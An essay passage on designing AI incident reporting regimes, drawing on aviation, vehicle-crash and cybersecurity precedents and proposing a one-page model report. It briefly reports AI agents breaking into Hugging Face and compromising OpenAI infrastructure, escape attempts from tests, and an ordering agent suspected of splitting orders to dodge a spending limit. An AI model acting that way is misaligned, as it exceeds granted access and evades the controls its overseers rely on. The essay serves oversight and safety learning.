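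The insurer can leave out the names of customers and employees, its prices and the wording of its instructions to the assistant. None of these would help another company find an old file in its own system. It should disclose that nobody was responsible for the document, even though this is embarrassing, because that is the problem other companies are most likely to share.

The insurer's lawyers should read the draft before publication, since a careless phrase such as "we ignored the problem" could cost a lot in court and might not be accurate. They should have a deadline, perhaps ten working days, and should have to explain each cut. If they cut the cause of the failure and leave the apology, the insurer will have embarrassed itself without giving other companies anything they can use.

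## Designing incident reporting so that others can learn

The insurer's account of its outdated claim deadline can help only the companies that come across it. A reporting regime is the set of rules and institutions that determine which incidents people report and what happens to the reports. Such a regime could send the account to the companies that need it, but governments set up many of these regimes for a different purpose.

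Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They distinguish between accountability, where an authority uses the reports to find out who was responsible and make them fix the problem or pay for it, and safety learning, where organizations use the reports to avoid the same failure. Few systems achieve both, because people who expect a fine don't voluntarily report their mistakes.

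The two goals also require different facts. An insurance regulator would ask how many customers got the old deadline and whether the insurer compensated them. Another insurer would ask which folder the assistant read and why nobody had updated it.

Wei and Heim's framework sets out seven choices in designing an incident reporting system: its goal; who sends and receives the reports; whether they concern safety, security or people's rights; how close to harm an event must come to be reported; whether reporting is compulsory; who learns the reporter's identity; and what the recipient does next.

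### What to report, and who reports it

A high severity threshold for reporting keeps the number of reports manageable but excludes most of the incidents that others could learn from. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. If the threshold is too low, though, product complaints can make the useful reports hard to find.

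A vague reporting threshold, or one with a loophole, lets companies decide for themselves whether to report. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, so companies stayed silent even when thieves had taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. A rule for AI could name events that anyone can recognize, such as "an agent changed live data without permission," instead of asking companies to report anything "significant."

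Incident reporting works for sudden failures, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, points out that it has trouble with harms that build up over time or recur in many places. For example, a hiring tool that rejects slightly too many older applicants doesn't fail on any particular day. To catch that, a reporting regime would need regular statistics from the organizations that use the tool.

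People outside the company running a system notice failures that the company misses. Most reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife reach the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) through one system. Air traffic staff contribute another 7 percent of all reports, and add information to a different 7 percent that the FAA had already received from others.

Consumers mostly complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll, 81 percent of consumers who reported a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. Deployers will therefore hear about many AI failures before developers do, and have to pass the reports on.

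People who want to report an AI failure have to work out where to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists several forms, including one from OpenAI for its own systems and others from MITRE ATLAS and the AI Vulnerability Database that cover many companies' products. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center offers a simpler model. It takes reports of many kinds of incident at a single contact point, then forwards those about chemical spills to the environmental agency and those about train accidents to the railroad agency.

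### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

Mandatory reporting brings in incidents that companies would rather not disclose. By one estimate, device manufacturers legally required to report supplied 90 percent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. The research group LawAI argues that a legal duty matters most when companies understand a technology much better than governments do.

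Voluntary reporting can capture near misses and unusual events that legislators didn't think to make reportable. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub that could, for example, receive a report from an AI laboratory that discovers a dangerous new ability in its model. But companies may ignore a voluntary system, or each may describe its failures differently. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) identifies both problems in healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

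A legal duty to report incidents can coexist with protection for the person who reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the example of European aviation, where the law makes some reports mandatory and others voluntary, and requires the authorities to remove identities. It also requires a "just culture," in which employers and officials don't punish staff for honest mistakes but can still punish gross negligence. But the law doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits, which would be an AI company's main worry.

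### How NASA handles pilots' reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA never received the warning.

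The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots hesitated to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA handed the work to the space agency NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes an event and puts their name and phone number on a separate strip of the form.
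2. NASA's analysts read the report. They pass accidents and crimes to the authorities with the name attached, so the system doesn't protect those.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask for details.
4. Staff remove the strip, stamp it with the date and send it back. They also delete names, airlines, dates and anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. This might be the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer.
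6. The report goes into a public database, and NASA reprints some of the most instructive ones in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anybody, except for accidents and crimes. If it discovers a reporter's violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was accidental, didn't reveal incompetence, and was the person's first in five years. The reporter must also use the stamped strip to prove that they wrote to NASA within ten days.

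The deadline gives people a reason to report quickly, and the limits stop reckless pilots from using reports as a permanent excuse. NASA has received more than 2 million reports, most of which it does not verify. The volume is evidence that pilots trust the system, but it doesn't show how many accidents the reports have prevented.

US railroads got a reporting system similar to aviation's, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the aviation system's success partly to the FAA involving the industry in designing it. They doubt that AI developers would be as willing to cooperate, since developers compete hard and already keep many technical details secret.

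The bargain is also less attractive in AI. An engineer has no government license to protect, and may be more afraid of losing their job. A company may be most afraid of lawsuits from its customers, which a regulator can't stop. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. Legislators could give AI incident reports similar protection while leaving the logs and other original records available to courts. Victims could then still prove what happened, and companies would risk less by explaining it.

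Removing names from incident reports protects deployers better than it protects leading laboratories. A report from an unnamed airline pilot could have come from any of thousands of people, but only a few companies could have trained a model that broke into Hugging Face. When a failure depends on a particular model, readers also need to know which one. The people running the reporting regime could tell the model's developer and customers, and leave its name out of the public version.

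### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) chose almost the opposite design in 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems.

| | NASA's aviation system | NHTSA's crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual workers | Manufacturers and operators |
| Duty | Voluntary | Compulsory, with penalties |
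| Events | Mostly mistakes and near misses | Crashes |
| Names | Removed | Company named |
| Main follow-up | Alerts and newsletters | Investigations and recalls |

The order helps hold companies to account. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. The case would have been much harder to bring without a reporting requirement.

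A rival could learn less from the crash reports. NHTSA publishes them, but it let companies treat as confidential the three items another engineer would most want to read: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The published data also leave out miles driven.

Other companies could learn more from Cruise's recall notice than from its crash reports, because in the notice Cruise explained that after certain collisions the software might try to pull over when it should stay still. Another company could simulate that situation the same afternoon. It is unknown whether any did, and neither the fines nor the recall is evidence that a rival changed its cars because of another company's report.

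Researchers could look for evidence that companies learn from each other's incident reports by picking a specific type of crash, such as driverless cars hitting chains or gates. They could then compare how often it happened per mile at other companies before and after the first detailed account came out. A fall only in that type of crash would suggest learning, whereas a fall in every type would suggest that the cars were improving generally.

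### Who investigates

A company investigating its own incident has the records and can start at once, but it has reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Outside investigators are more credible, but they may not get access.

In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, proposed that AI companies log cases in which agents act against people's intentions and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behavior disappears. The work could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing the basic facts first.

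METR soon tried a smaller version. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days working at OpenAI to study the Hugging Face break-in. Their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, focused on July 7 to 13. It left out earlier incidents in training, the models' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI had investigated. The team wrote that OpenAI hadn't removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

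That is valuable, and much more than outsiders usually get. But other laboratories most need to know what causes such behavior and whether the planned fix will work, and six days of work, mostly on one week of behavior, were unlikely to settle either question.

Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, object that the only outsiders to examine the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. In a Common Dreams article, they call for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. Dixon and Frase also want an independent investigation agency. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't regulate or fine anyone. It lets manufacturers and airlines take part in the technical work, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Under federal law, people suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions as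 evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collect.

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that operators, regulators and investigators need to be separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. An investigator may also need to criticize the regulator, as the Kemeny Commission did after Three Mile Island. The drawback is that another agency would have to compete with AI laboratories for expert staff. The agency could start with perhaps ten investigations a year, focusing on failures that are likely to occur at other organizations too.

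### What to publish, how fast, and who follows up

*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests that standardized reports should avoid written accounts and use broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide any one company. Courts and researchers could see more detail. This protects privacy well, but the home insurer couldn't learn what to change from a count of 40 "permission failures". NASA's database contains written accounts with the names removed. That approach seems better for learning, as long as somebody checks that the remaining details don't identify the company.

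If companies report early and add the cause later, readers need to know which version they have. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that marks each report as initial, follow-up or final and gives all reports on the same incident one number. For each date or estimate, the reporter has to choose "known," "estimated" or "unknown." The recipient should send every correction to everyone who received the original.

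Few regimes check whether recipients act on a warning. NASA can send an alert but can't make an airport repaint a runway. The NTSB can't force anyone to act either, but it keeps a public record of each recommendation and marks whether the response was acceptable. By law, the US Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. An AI regime could ask the companies it warns for a similar answer, and it would be enough for a company to say that it had checked and its agent couldn't do what the warning described.

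### The competing proposals

Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose three reporting channels under one national standard. Organizations would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily. Members of the public could also report what they saw. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase favor compulsory reporting of all incidents and near misses, however minor, in their later work.

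The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to write many of those reports, disagrees. It distinguishes reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, from sharing, in which companies and others exchange information continually. It thinks near misses and other events below the reporting threshold usually belong in voluntary sharing. It argues that companies would stop telling colleagues about near misses if doing so created a duty to report them to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar division, in which companies must report deaths and infrastructure failures but can choose whether to report near misses.

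A 2026 paper from GovAI, a research group on AI governance, recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. Abraham and colleagues suggest giving companies protection from liability, or credit with the regulator, for disclosing near misses. India's guidelines go in this direction by separating the national incident database from any threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). That survey found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the instruments it covered.

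METR's proposal is about investigation, so it could work with any of these. The main disagreement is over near misses. The Forum's concern about swamping the authorities is reasonable, but its solution depends on goodwill. Its own sharing arrangement has started with six companies, and the railroads' system shows how easily a voluntary scheme can end up with few members.

A compromise would be to require developers of the most powerful models to report the number of near misses of each type every three months, and to leave the detailed accounts voluntary and protected. Counting takes little work once a company has decided what to log. If one laboratory reported 30 blocked attempts to escape from a test and the others reported none, an investigator would know whom to ask, and the others would have a reason to check their monitoring.

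### Cost, secrecy and attackers

The cost of a reporting regime depends more on who reads the reports than on who writes them. Suppose a company spends 40 hours writing a report, and 400 other companies each spend two hours reading it and checking their systems. At $100 an hour, writing the report costs $4,000 and using it costs $80,000. If 15 of the readers fix a flaw that had a one in ten chance of costing them $100,000, the report saves $150,000 on average, which is more than the $84,000 total cost. If 4,000 companies receive the report and only the same 15 fix a flaw, the regime loses more than half a million dollars on average.

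An incident reporting regime has to choose carefully who receives each report, perhaps by picking organizations whose AI systems serve the same purpose as the one that failed. It should also avoid requiring the same report several times. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have set at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets, and some will respond to a reporting law by writing less down. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms do this when they expect lawyers to use their records. To prevent this, the law could require companies to keep the original logs for a fixed period. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers retain such records and give them to investigators on request. The public report can then be short and leave out sensitive material, such as a model's written reasoning.

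Security researchers usually warn the manufacturer privately and publish later, so that attackers don't learn about flaws before they are fixed. Google's Project Zero normally gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw. This works less well for faults in a model's behavior, because a developer may be unable to remove them completely. A reporting system can still publish a general lesson, such as "don't let an agent delete its own backups."

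A central store of unpublished reports would also attract attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that somebody had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believed they hadn't reached anything sensitive. A reporting regime should delete identities once its analysts have finished with them, as NASA does, so that a later breach can't expose them.

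Some incidents will go unreported under even the best rules. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that after researchers at Transluce compiled their own data on AI agents' misbehavior, the earliest known activity moved from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. The people running a reporting system can estimate how many incidents it misses by comparing two sources. Suppose companies report 60 incidents, the public reports 40, and 24 are on both lists. The public's list contains 24 of the companies' 60, or 40 percent. If it also contains 40 percent of all incidents, there were 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 in total, and 24 of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because an incident that one group notices is often easy for the other to notice too.

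### A model report

Suppose a food wholesaler's AI agent orders far too much stock one night. The form from Sidhu and colleagues would record the dates, the system, the harm and the suspected causes. Another company also needs to know what the agent had permission to do, what stopped it, and how to test for the same problem. The report could still fit on one page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who should read this | Any company whose AI agent spends money on the basis of a data feed |
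| Task | The agent checks our stock and orders more. It had placed about 7,000 orders in 11 months. |
| Permissions | It can spend up to $5,000 an order without approval. |
| What happened | In 50 minutes it placed 64 unnecessary orders with one supplier, worth $249,600. We canceled 58. Fees and spoiled food cost us $9,200. |
| Conditions | A software update broke the stock feed, which then showed zero for every product. Nobody was on duty. |
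| Safeguards that failed | Our spending limit covered each order but not the total. The alarm went to an inbox that nobody reads at night. |
| Safeguard that worked | The supplier's $250,000 credit limit blocked the next order. We hadn't planned on this. |
| Cause and confidence | Known: the feed sends zeros when it loses its connection. We reproduced this. Known: we had set no daily limit. Suspected: the agent split large orders to stay under $5,000. |
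| Remedy | Ordinary code, which the agent can't change, now caps spending at $20,000 a day and stops all orders if more than 5 percent of products show zero. |
| Test | In a copy that can't reach suppliers, set all stock to zero and run the agent for an hour. Ours spent more than $20,000 in 10 out of 10 runs before the change and nothing in 20 out of 20 after it. |
| Still unknown | Whether other models would do the same. We will send an update by March 1. |

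The wholesaler has left out its name, its supplier's name and the agent's instructions, none of which a reader needs. It would tell the reporting regime which model it used, so that the model's developer could look for similar cases.

The line about the credit limit is easy to omit, because the limit wasn't the wholesaler's doing. But a reader with 30 suppliers can learn from it that the same failure could cost far more than $9,200. The test matters most, because a manager can use it to find out in an hour whether the report applies, without knowing anything about the wholesaler or agreeing with its explanation.

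### Measuring whether anyone learned

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, arrangements for sharing, and published records of specific cases. These are sensible criteria, but a country could meet all five without any company changing what it does.

A better measure is the share of recipients that checked their own systems. Suppose 400 companies receive the wholesaler's report and 120 of them, or 30 percent, run the test. Of those, 18 find the same flaw and 15 fix it within two months. If the flaw is equally common among the 280 that didn't run the test, another 42 companies still have it. The people running the regime should then spend their time reminding companies to run the test, because most companies that find the flaw fix it.

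The rate of repeats per deployment should also fall. If there were 10 failures of the same kind among 1,000 deployments in the year before the report and 12 among 2,000 in the year after, the rate fell from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, but with so few cases chance could easily explain the drop. A better reporting system will also record more of the repeats, which can make it look as if it is failing when it is working.

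The regime could avoid both problems by testing companies' systems directly. It could pick two mild hazards, send a warning about one to a random half of its members and a warning about the other to the rest, and test a sample of companies from both halves for both hazards three months later. Each half would serve as the control group for the other half's warning. If the two halves did equally well on both tests, companies hadn't learned anything from the warnings, however many people had opened them. The regime would then send both warnings to everyone, preferably after rewriting them.
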